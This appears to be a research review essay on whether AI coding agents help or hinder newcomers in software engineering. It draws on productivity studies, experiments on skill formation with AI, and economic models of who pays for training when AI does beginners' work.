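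Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent with weeks in which the same engineer did not. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days. More junior engineers and the more senior managers gained more than that. Newer and longer-serving staff also gained more than those with a middling number of years at the company. The researchers distrust the very large gain among engineers in their first year. They left out anyone with less than six months at the company, but the rest may still have been settling in, which raises output with or without AI.

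The Microsoft data contradict the idea that only seniors benefit from agents, but they have limits. People may use agents more in weeks when their work is easier, a count of pull requests ignores difficulty, and all three researchers work for a company that sells AI tools. Demirer and colleagues, whose study includes agents, likewise find larger gains among less active developers, though some of these may be busy seniors who rarely code.

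In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas suggests that trials and broader data may differ because of who adopts AI. Everyone in a trial's treatment group gets the tool, but outside trials people choose whether to use it, and skilled and experienced workers may be more likely to do so. At Microsoft, junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers. But in the data from Daniotti and colleagues, beginners used AI more and gained less, so adoption can't be the whole explanation.

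### A larger percentage gain can leave a wider gap

These studies compare people's output with AI to their own earlier output or to that of similar people without AI. An employer choosing whom to hire needs to know how a newcomer with AI compares with a senior who also has it, which percentage gains don't show.

AI can raise newcomers' output by a larger percentage than senior staff's and still widen the gap between them. Suppose a senior engineer finishes ten changes a week and a newcomer finishes four. If AI raises the senior's output by 20% and the newcomer's by 30%, the senior finishes 12 and the newcomer 5.2, so the gap grows from 6 changes to 6.8. The newcomer would have to triple their original output to match the senior's 12.

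A newcomer doesn't have to match a senior to be worth hiring, since newcomers are paid less. At half a senior's salary, half the output would be enough, provided the work is as good and takes no more of other people's time to check. The findings on code review make it doubtful for now that newcomers' work takes no more time to check.

### Knowing the field and knowing how to code

Years of experience bring both programming skill and knowledge of what the program is for. AI-fluent newcomers can get much of the programming skill from an agent, so their prospects depend on how much the other knowledge matters.

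The closest evidence is a June 2026 Anthropic study of coding sessions by about 235,000 people. According to the guide *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic rated users' expertise in each session instead of relying on job titles, so the same person could count as an expert in one session and a novice in another. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Most of the advantage therefore comes with moderate knowledge of the task, and deep expertise adds little more. That is encouraging for newcomers willing to spend a year or two learning the field. But users chose their own tasks, and experts probably took on harder ones, which would make deep expertise look less useful than it is.

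Interviews with developers also suggest that familiarity matters more than rank. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study with 20 participants, seniors gave agents small pieces of work and insisted on changes short enough to review. Juniors did much the same in code they already knew, and one avoided giving AI tasks they doubted they could do themselves. The groups differed more in how they rated their ability to code without AI, with a median of 5 for seniors and between 3 and 4 for juniors. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on 13 observed work sessions and a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that professionals control what agents do instead of "vibe coding", or accepting code without much checking.

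Keeping control of an agent requires someone who can tell when it is wrong. A developer in the Microsoft survey doubted that juniors could use the tools as effectively because they "don't know what they don't know". An essay from Brookings makes a similar argument about doctors and lawyers. AI is much less helpful with a patient whose symptoms are unusual, or a case unlike any that the courts have seen, and whether it helps at all then depends on the user's own expertise. Most engineering faults are familiar, but designers have usually dealt with those, so the ones that injure people are often unusual.

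AI models don't yet supply the judgment a newcomer may lack. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A person still has to bring the model's output up to standard, and a newcomer can do this only if they can see where it falls short.

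### What happens to pay and entry when the easy tasks go

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson offer another reason why a tool that helps beginners could shut them out. Hosseini and Lichtinger model how many workers firms need, while Autor and Thompson look at how many people can do the work that remains once machines take over part of a job.

Over the past 40 years, computers partly automated the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost their easy tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the harder ones, such as reconciling accounts that did not match. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell 32% and wages rose 39%. Inventory clerks lost their hardest tasks because scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which left them to count and stock shelves. More people could do that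 work, so employment rose 175% and wages fell 13%.

To test the idea more broadly, Autor and Thompson scored the tasks of 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018 by how specialized the vocabulary needed to describe them was. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall.

Autor and Thompson note that basic coding may be a minor chore for a senior engineer but the main expertise of a junior developer. An AI that writes basic code would then make the senior engineer's remaining work more specialized, as happened to accounting clerks, while taking away what the junior was paid for. If AI also took over the senior engineer's expert tasks, more people could do the job and its pay would fall, as happened to inventory clerks. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg describes roughly this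 future, in which newcomers overtake better programmers. If Autor and Thompson are right, there would then be more jobs for graduates, but at lower wages.

The two models suggest different remedies. If fewer graduates qualify because the remaining work is harder, better training would get more of them hired, but if firms simply need fewer people, it would mostly change which graduates get the jobs. Pay could help distinguish the models, because harder requirements should raise pay for those who meet them, while weak demand should hold pay down. Software firms now ask for more experience under the same job titles, which fits the first model. But the payroll data show no clear link between AI exposure and young people's starting salaries, so the evidence on pay doesn't favor either model.

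### Where newcomers match seniors

A newcomer with a good AI agent can probably match a senior engineer on small, self-contained software when tests can show whether it works and mistakes do little harm. Examples include a prototype, an internal tool, or a script in a programming language neither knows. The agent supplies most of the skill here, and the senior's years on other projects add little.

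Newcomers fall behind where the work depends on knowledge that the agent lacks and tests don't capture. For example, the reasons for a large old codebase's design may exist only in colleagues' memories, which makes it harder for a newcomer to change. Newcomers are also weaker at reviewing someone else's code, breaking a vague problem into pieces that an agent can handle, and noticing that a requirement is itself wrong. For now, an engineer who knows the device and has learned to use agents is a safer choice for such work than a newcomer who knows only the agents. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies gave newcomers and seniors the same agent and the same job.

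### What would settle the comparison

A direct test would give everyone the same agent and the same task, so that only the people differed. METR piloted a suitable design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave participants eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. A fixed task prevents developers from holding back work that they don't want to do without AI.

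Researchers could replace the two models with four groups of people: device engineers who code well, device engineers who rarely code, strong programmers new to devices, and graduates new to both. Each person would use the same agent to write and verify the alarm software for an infusion pump. The researchers would plant a few faults beforehand, including a requirement that is wrong in a way only someone familiar with pumps would suspect. Experts who didn't know who had done the work would then count the faults each person missed and log the hours they spent checking.

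If the programmers new to devices caught as many faults as the device engineers, the case for long experience would be much weaker, at least for this kind of work. If they finished sooner but missed the incorrect requirement, firms would still need people who know pumps to check their work. Comparing the two groups of device engineers would also show whether it is worth teaching experienced staff to code now that agents can do so much of it.

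## Whether people who learn the job with AI still become experts

Today's senior engineers learned to check work by doing a lot of it themselves. People starting now can hand much of that work to an AI agent from their first week, and nobody yet knows whether they will develop the same judgment.

Many who expect junior hiring to recover believe AI speeds up learning, while the Queen's University academics warn that it may let people skip the effort they learn from. Both can be true of the same person. An engineer may learn something about a pump by asking an agent why its alarm test failed, but may learn nothing by telling the agent to fix the test. In the model from Friebel and colleagues, faster learning would raise a junior's yearly chance of qualifying as a senior, and skipped effort would lower it.

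A beginner who produces good work with AI may understand it or may only be passing on what the AI produced, and you can't tell which from the work alone. The most informative studies therefore let people use AI for a while, then take it away and test what they can do.

### Support agents when the AI went down

The strongest evidence of faster learning at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used records of 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI tool in stages. During each customer chat, the tool suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. New agents resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

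That could be learning or copying, which is why the researchers avoid the phrase "learning curve". To tell the two apart, they looked at outages, when the tool failed for minutes or hours and agents had to write every reply themselves. In outages one month after agents got the tool, they handled chats about as slowly as they had before using it, but in outages after three months, they were faster than before.

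Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month kept a gain during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents learned by trying a suggestion and watching how the customer reacted. Agents had also received little training before the tool arrived, only brief weekly coaching sessions in which managers reviewed a few chats and often just told them to be quicker. A junior engineer whose colleagues review every change already gets much better feedback.

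The outage results are noisy. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages and 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. Agents are unlikely to have done better without the tool, so the chats that came in during outages were probably different. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem, and they had little data beyond five months. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may already have been quicker learners.

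Support agents find out within a minute or so whether a reply worked. An engineer who accepts an AI agent's test procedure for a pump may not find out for years what it failed to test, so the same kind of learning is less likely.

### Pupils who lost access to a chatbot

In schools, the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how the tool responds. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practice algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, and its gains did not differ significantly from the tutor group's.

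Bastani and colleagues had a less encouraging result in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in Turkey in the fall of 2023, over four 90-minute math sessions. One group practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took a test without AI.

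KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse on the test. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice but only matched the textbook group on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well, and a manager who judges junior engineers by their output with AI could make the same mistake.

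### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from Anthropic, reports the experiment closest to an engineer's working life. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

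The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large given that the groups worked differently for only an hour. AI users were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

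The gap was widest on debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to learn the concept to get past them. The AI group ran into far fewer of these.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

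| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
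| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took about as long as those without AI, who averaged 23 minutes. Some people who let the assistant write the code also scored high, and retyping its code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. People who asked for explanations tended to learn more, while those who handed errors back to the AI had the worst results.

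These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Stronger programmers may ask better questions. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the trial concerns professionals learning something new rather than beginners learning the trade. It also tested people on concepts they had used only minutes before, as Anthropic points out. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user, but they did not test this.

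Shen and Tamkin's quiz on the Trio library tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand its design, which anyone supervising an agent needs to do. They deliberately left out questions that required writing code. Their quiz is therefore relevant even if, as Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, expertise is turning into the ability to direct AI systems and judge work that one couldn't have produced. Rousse and Scapini themselves worry that AI may remove the entry-level work through which people have acquired judgment, and they want mentors to guide how newcomers use AI.

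### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

There are longer studies in medicine of skilled people doing safety-critical work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera, and AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors' detection rates, the share of examinations in which they find at least one growth, measure a skill that matters to patients.

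A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues caused wide concern in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The margin of error on the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or in season could explain some of the fall.

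A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% afterward. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. The six experienced doctors' detection rates barely changed.

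Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. Their margins of error are wide, so the result is better read as "no large effect" than as "no effect". After adjustment for differences between doctors, the data are consistent with a final rate of about 27% to 39% for the less experienced group and about 23% to 31% for the experienced doctors. The range for the experienced doctors just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different growths.

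Neither study covers people who learned the job with AI from the beginning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking. The comparison is less precise than its 6,000 patients suggest, because the difference could come from the talents or teachers of just six doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily be chance.

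Together, the colonoscopy studies provide no firm evidence that AI erodes skill, and slight evidence that it can help trainees. They apply only partly to engineering, because the AI marks a spot on the screen but the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. An engineer who has an agent write and run a test procedure no longer does the task at all, and the experiments with students and programmers suggest that learning suffers when people delegate work this way.

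### What junior developers say about their own learning

Two interview studies from July 2026 describe how people starting in software learn the job with AI. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. The newcomers decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. They gave it routine tasks such as page layouts and automated tests, and made decisions about architecture and business rules themselves. One, however, let AI write a rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to undo the work.

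Most of the 13 juniors said they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading documentation and making mistakes. Twelve had also stopped asking senior colleagues how to do things, and asked only whether their work fitted the company's rules and design. This saves the seniors time, but basic questions used to show them what a junior had not understood. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now need to look for those gaps.

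For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work, all in South Korea. Most of the seniors said that AI now did the simple tasks they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder who had let many juniors go saw no effect on productivity, and doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (less than $100). The founder had learned the trade by doing the kind of work once given to juniors. A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that what juniors there did and learned had hardly changed.

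The students felt they had little choice about using AI. One tried to do assignments unaided but gave up because everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores. The same student earned equal grades in two similar courses but felt they learned far more in the one where they did more of the work themselves.

Interviews like these are good for learning how people make decisions and for finding changes that no survey would have asked about, such as a change in the questions seniors are asked. They can't show how common any of this is, because both teams recruited largely through personal contacts. They also can't show that anyone learned less, because each newcomer has only one career to judge by. One Brazilian developer expects never to be as good as people who trained before AI, but can't know that. People also judge themselves poorly. Nearly all the Brazilian developers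 thought AI made others dependent, and nearly all denied that it had made them dependent. The developers in METR's 2025 trial also misjudged how AI affected their speed.

### From hours and months to years

The experiments with students and programmers lasted hours, and the study of support agents followed most people for a few months, but an engineer may need a decade to become an expert on one kind of device. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), found that the effects of generative AI did not vary significantly with how long students used it. This is mild evidence that short studies are not misleading about the effects over a course, but it is little evidence about the effects over a career.

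Short-run losses in learning could fade, since a programmer who learned little about Trio in an hour would probably learn it later if the job kept requiring it, and people forget much of what they learn in an hour anyway. But the losses could also build up, because debugging one system teaches habits that help with the next, and someone who never acquires them would find each new problem harder.

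Researchers disagree about what expertise is, but in all the main accounts it requires experience with many cases. In the Dreyfus model, which Rousse and Scapini use, beginners follow explicit rules, and experts recognize from long familiarity what a situation calls for. The psychologist Fernand Gobet disputes this, arguing that experts draw on a large store of patterns and still search and analyze as they go. On either view, an engineer learns to distrust a tank's steady reading by seeing many tanks.

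With AI, juniors could handle more cases but learn less from each. Suppose a junior used to trace 50 faults a year by hand and now deals with 150 using an agent. If they learn half as much from each fault, they gain the equivalent of 75 traced by hand and become an expert sooner. If they learn a fifth as much, they gain the equivalent of only 30. The experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether juniors work out why each fault occurred. A busy firm has little reason to make sure they do, since the fault is fixed either way.

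The evidence is strong enough to say that people who hand whole tasks to AI learn less from those tasks. It doesn't show that a generation that starts out with AI will fail to become experts, because some newcomers already use AI in ways that preserve learning. The risk is probably greatest in work where mistakes stay hidden, since newcomers there get fewer corrections from the job itself.

### What would settle whether newcomers become experts

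To settle the question, a study would need to follow new engineers for at least five years. Employers would randomly assign graduates to one of three sets of rules. One group could use AI however they liked. Another would have to explain the AI's work to a colleague before submitting it. The last would do a fixed share of tasks, such as tracing faults, without AI. Every year, each engineer would look for planted faults in an unfamiliar product, once with AI and once without, and graders who did not know the engineer's group would score the results. The study would randomize rules rather than tools because any tool on sale in the first year would be obsolete by the fifth.

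By a common rule of thumb, each group in such a study would need about 16 people divided by the square of the effect size, measured in standard deviations. For a gap like the one Shen and Tamkin found (0.74), that is about 29 people per group. If the long-run gap were half as big, each group would need about 117 people, or 175 if a third of them changed jobs before the end. That would take more than 500 graduates in all. Assigning whole teams, so that juniors under different rules don't share the same mentors, would raise the number further. Researchers would also have to check who followed the rules, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

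Coding agents also have outages, which researchers could study as a cheaper first step. Software companies record who changed what and when, so researchers could repeat the support study's comparison with juniors who had used agents for three months, a year and two years. If those who had used agents longer found and fixed faults faster when the agent was down, and their fixes held up, that would suggest they were learning. If they did worse than juniors with the same time in the job who had used agents less, that would be the first direct evidence from real engineering work to support the worry about skipped effort.

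## Who pays for training when AI does the beginners' work

Even if beginners can become experts while working with AI, their training takes years, and someone has to pay for it. Juniors have traditionally covered much of the cost by doing routine work for less than it is worth to their employers. AI agents now do more and more of that work.

### The training bargain

Suppose a junior test engineer costs a pump maker $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, plus $30,000 worth of senior colleagues' time, and produces test scripts and bench work worth $120,000. The firm loses $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over three years. After that, the engineer's work is worth $200,000 a year, so if the firm pays them $180,000, it recovers its loss in a year and a half. Now suppose an AI agent writes the test scripts, which made up $60,000 of the junior's $120,000 in work. The firm then loses $70,000 a year on the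 junior, or $210,000 over three years, and needs more than ten years to recover it.

Few engineers stay that long, partly because other firms want them. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer $195,000 and still come out ahead. The economist Gary Becker identified this poaching problem long before AI, and it underlies Luis Garicano's worry about training. It is less severe for knowledge that is useful only in-house, such as how a firm's own pumps fail. Garicano notes in Silicon Continent that law firms were able to get around it by billing a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered the cost of training before the associate left.

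Firms that train engineers well do seem more likely to lose them to other employers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study of a Fortune 500 company by Emanuel and colleagues. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other employers were then more likely to hire them away.

Few juniors have the savings to pay for training in cash, and loans are hard to get because a lender can't repossess what a borrower has learned. So juniors mainly exchange their labor for training, and AI is making that labor less valuable. Economists have recently built three models of the consequences. In one, the problem lies in the profit employers make from training; in another, in the quality of the people juniors learn from; and in the third, in the timing of hiring.

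### When training still pays

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models a senior who trains a junior. The junior can't pay upfront and can't be held to a promise to stay, so the senior passes on knowledge gradually and keeps the value of the junior's work in the meantime. In the model, AI can do everything up to a certain level, so a junior has to know more than that to be useful.

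The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio," which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and it takes just as long. Below *e*, the senior has less useful knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

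A stripped-down version of the problem shows where *e* comes from. Assume that the junior works unpaid and discounts future income by 20% a year. Someone who could already earn $100,000 a year elsewhere will stay for another unpaid year only if they finish it able to earn about $122,000. The junior's output therefore has to grow at the discount rate, *r*. Longer training gives the senior more years of the junior's work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The value to the senior at the start is

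length of training × *e*^(−*r* × length) × output when trained

This is highest when training lasts 1/*r* years, which is five years here. The junior then starts at 1/*e* of their final output, or about 37%. If AI can already do work at that level, the junior has to start higher, which leaves less to teach.

The table applies this to a pump engineer. The employer's gain is the value of the junior's work at the start of training, with no salary or hiring costs subtracted, so real gains would be smaller.

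| Case | Trained engineer's yearly output | Yearly output of a novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Training (years) | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | | | 5 | $552,000 |
| AI also helps experts | $450,000 | $150,000 | 3 | 5 | $828,000 |
| AI does not help experts | $300,000 | $150,000 | 2 | 3.5 | $520,000 |
| AI nearly matches experts | $300,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | $228,000 |

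With a ratio of 3, training is more profitable than before because AI has made experts more valuable. With a ratio of 2, the employer loses a little, and the gain collapses only when AI comes close to the expert's level. A ratio below *e* is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the gain has collapsed. If AI raised the trained engineer's output to $340,000, the ratio would be only 2.3, yet the employer would gain $614,000, more than before AI.

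Whether a firm keeps training also depends on the cost of onboarding. Garicano (2025) warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk of collapse is greatest where that cost is high. In the example, an employer that spends $250,000 on each newcomer would still train in every case but the last.

Many summaries use the ratio's older definition, from an earlier version of the paper, in which Garicano and Rayo compared the trained person with AI working alone. Rayo also uses this comparison in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). The older and newer measures should be close if a novice who barely beats the AI produces about as much as it does. The newer one compares two people, so it is easier to see what a firm would have to measure.

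The main weakness is the assumption that seniors control what juniors learn. A senior lawyer may be able to hold back the best cases, but engineers also learn from the product, published standards and AI. The ratio would also be hard to measure, because the skill a novice needs to beat AI changes with every new model.

### Fewer juniors beside the best experts

Juniors might hold as many jobs as before but learn less in them. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert who takes on work needs several novices for the routine tasks. A novice who works beside an expert picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled. The best experts each pass their skill on to more than one person, so the next generation is better on average, and the economy grows.

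Automation raises output immediately, because machines do the tasks they take over better than novices. But each expert then needs fewer novices, 1.2 instead of 1.7 in Ide's worked example. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts took on all the novices before automation, and the best 83 do afterward. Every novice still has a job, but some now learn from experts who weren't good enough to take anyone on before.

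Growth slows as a result. It depends on the number of novices per expert, raised to a power that reflects how far the very best experts stand above the rest. With that power set at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. If a period is ten years, as the discount rate in the example implies, annual growth falls from 2.7% to 0.9%. Output jumps 68% when firms automate, but after about 30 years it is no higher than it would have been without the extra automation, and it falls further behind from then on. The numbers are illustrative, and Ide did not fit them to any real economy.

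Automation can leave people worse off overall if they give enough weight to the future. Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they can only offer labor, and wages can't go below zero. The best experts therefore have no reason to consider the future income that novices lose when a machine replaces them.

Some evidence suggests that early placements affect later careers. Ide cites research showing that economists who graduated into weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward. In Spain, people whose first employer was large went on to earn more. Evidence that AI is moving juniors to smaller firms is still anecdotal, mainly press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

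The model's prediction reverses if AI frees up enough of experts' time. An expert who needs fewer novices per project but runs three projects instead of one could train more people. The code review studies so far suggest that AI isn't freeing up this time, since reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. The loss of training also shrinks if AI takes over only tasks that taught novices nothing, and Ide shows that automating these doesn't harm learning. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

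### Hiring freezes and lost cohorts

Friebel and colleagues focus on the timing of hiring. In their basic model, a firm has a fixed amount of work, and seniors are more productive than juniors. When AI makes everyone more productive, the firm still has all its seniors, so it adjusts only by employing fewer juniors.

The firm from the earlier example has 100 seniors and needs 28 juniors to keep that number steady. Suppose a senior does three times as much work as a junior, so the firm does 328 units of work a year, 300 of them by seniors. If AI makes everyone 5% more productive, the seniors can do 315 units, leaving 13 for juniors, which takes only 12 people. Twenty of last year's 28 are still juniors, since the others have left or qualified, so the firm hires nobody and lets eight go.

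Twelve juniors produce only about two new seniors, while five seniors leave. The next year the firm needs 21 juniors and hires 12, well above its normal intake of eight. It hires nine the year after that, then settles at about 95 seniors and 26 juniors, the same proportion as before. A 5% gain in productivity shuts out an entire year's graduates, the "lost cohort", while those who graduate a year later find it unusually easy to get hired.

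If seniors are much more productive than juniors, the firm can alternate several times between hiring too many juniors and too few. With the turnover in this example, that happens only if a senior does more than 5.3 times as much as a junior. The swings would probably also be slower than the model's charts suggest. In one simulation by Friebel and colleagues, 41% of seniors leave in each period. If 5% of seniors left each year, one period would last about ten years.

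Faster learning permanently lowers the number of juniors, as the earlier example showed, but only after a delay. If the yearly chance of qualifying doubles to 40%, nothing changes in the first year. Then ten juniors qualify instead of five, so the firm has 105 seniors and needs only 13 juniors. It eventually settles at about 104 seniors and 15 juniors.

Both results assume that the amount of work is fixed. When Friebel and colleagues let new firms enter and customers buy more as prices fall, junior hiring rises at first if demand is strong enough, because the new firms can't find enough seniors. That boom later leads to a glut of seniors and a hiring freeze. Firms in the basic model can also dismiss people at no cost, whereas American firms have mostly kept the juniors they had and hired fewer new ones.

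### How long a freeze stays hidden

The earlier example of a firm with no juniors at all made the loss look quicker than it usually would be. A firm that stops hiring normally keeps the juniors it has, and they go on qualifying. Each year 95% of seniors stay, and 18% of juniors stay and qualify (0.9 × 0.2), so after one year the firm has

0.95 × 100 + 0.18 × 28 = 100 seniors

At first, the freeze doesn't change the number of seniors. But only 72% of the juniors stay without qualifying, which leaves 20, so after another year the firm has 95 + 0.18 × 20, or about 99 seniors. After that, the losses grow.

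Juniors who hand too much of their work to AI may learn more slowly. If only a tenth of juniors qualify each year, the firm needs 56 of them to maintain a staff of 100 seniors.

| Years since the firm stopped hiring | Seniors if a fifth of juniors qualify each year | Juniors left | Seniors if a tenth qualify each year | Juniors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 56 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 45 |
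| 5 | 90 | 5 | 93 | 19 |
| 10 | 72 | 1 | 77 | 7 |

The firm with slow learners looks better throughout because it started with twice as many juniors, who are still working their way up. This makes the freeze easier to miss. The freeze is also harder to undo, because juniors who qualify take an average of 5.3 years instead of 3.6, and fewer than half of new recruits ever qualify, compared with nearly two-thirds.

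If both firms go back to their normal intake after five years, the number of seniors keeps falling, to 82 in year ten at the firm with faster learners and to 84 in year twelve at the other. To get back to 100 seniors after five years of renewed hiring, the firm with faster learners would have to take on 18 juniors a year instead of its usual 8, and the other would need 27 instead of 11. The smaller group of seniors would have to supervise those extra juniors.

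Real delays are probably longer than these, because everyone in the equation has the same chance of qualifying each year, including the first, and nobody becomes an expert in flight controls in a year.

### Whether firms see it coming

In Friebel and colleagues' model, managers foresee the loss of seniors and still freeze hiring. Firms hire only as many juniors as today's work requires, because the future value of an extra junior is lower than the salary. This holds even when a senior trained in-house is more productive than one hired from outside.

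Hiring extra juniors would not help much in this model, since people learn only by doing tasks and the new hires would have to share the same tasks. To train more seniors, the firm would have to give juniors work that its existing seniors could do, and pay those seniors to be idle. That would leave shareholders worse off, so a farsighted firm may make the same cuts as a shortsighted one.

In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) gave recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms descriptions of future automation and asked about their plans for training positions. Firms planned larger cuts when they expected AI to take over more tasks and to do so sooner.

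The researchers separated cuts that firms make because they expect to need fewer specialists from cuts they make even though they will need as many as before. The second kind, which the researchers call an erosion of the training pipeline, accounted for less than a third of the average reduction. Its share was substantially larger where automation was intensive and in occupations that are routine or exposed to AI.

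Most of the planned cuts therefore reflect firms' forecasts that they will need fewer trained people. The cuts will do little harm if those forecasts are right, but firms that overestimate what AI will be able to do will be short of specialists without having decided to take that risk. The experiment measured stated plans, and Swiss firms have a stronger tradition of training apprentices than American ones, so the balance elsewhere could well be worse.

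### If AI takes over senior work too

All three models were built around AI that mainly does beginners' work. In Garicano and Rayo's model, AI approaching expert level pushes the ratio toward 1, and employers stop training, as in the last row of the pump engineer's table. Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight that society could then start losing knowledge instead of accumulating it.

Firms would have less reason to pay for training whether AI acts alone or only advises people. Garicano expects expert-level AI that acts alone to replace many experts as well as beginners, leaving perhaps a tiny group for problems beyond its reach, so firms would need fewer trained people. If AI only gives advice, novices come close to expert performance almost immediately and experience loses much of its value, so firms would gain less from training them.

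In the model from Friebel and colleagues, AI that does senior work leaves fewer tasks for people, so a firm needs fewer seniors and fewer juniors. If AI took over half the work at their example firm, which starts with 100 seniors, the firm would eventually need 50 seniors and 14 juniors. If it dismissed no seniors and 5% of them left each year, it would have no work for a junior for about 12 years.

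Ide leaves this case for future research but expects much existing tacit knowledge to stay valuable, because people will still have to judge when AI's output is reliable. AI might also pass on tacit knowledge by showing novices many examples and answering their questions. Novices would then depend less on finding a good mentor.

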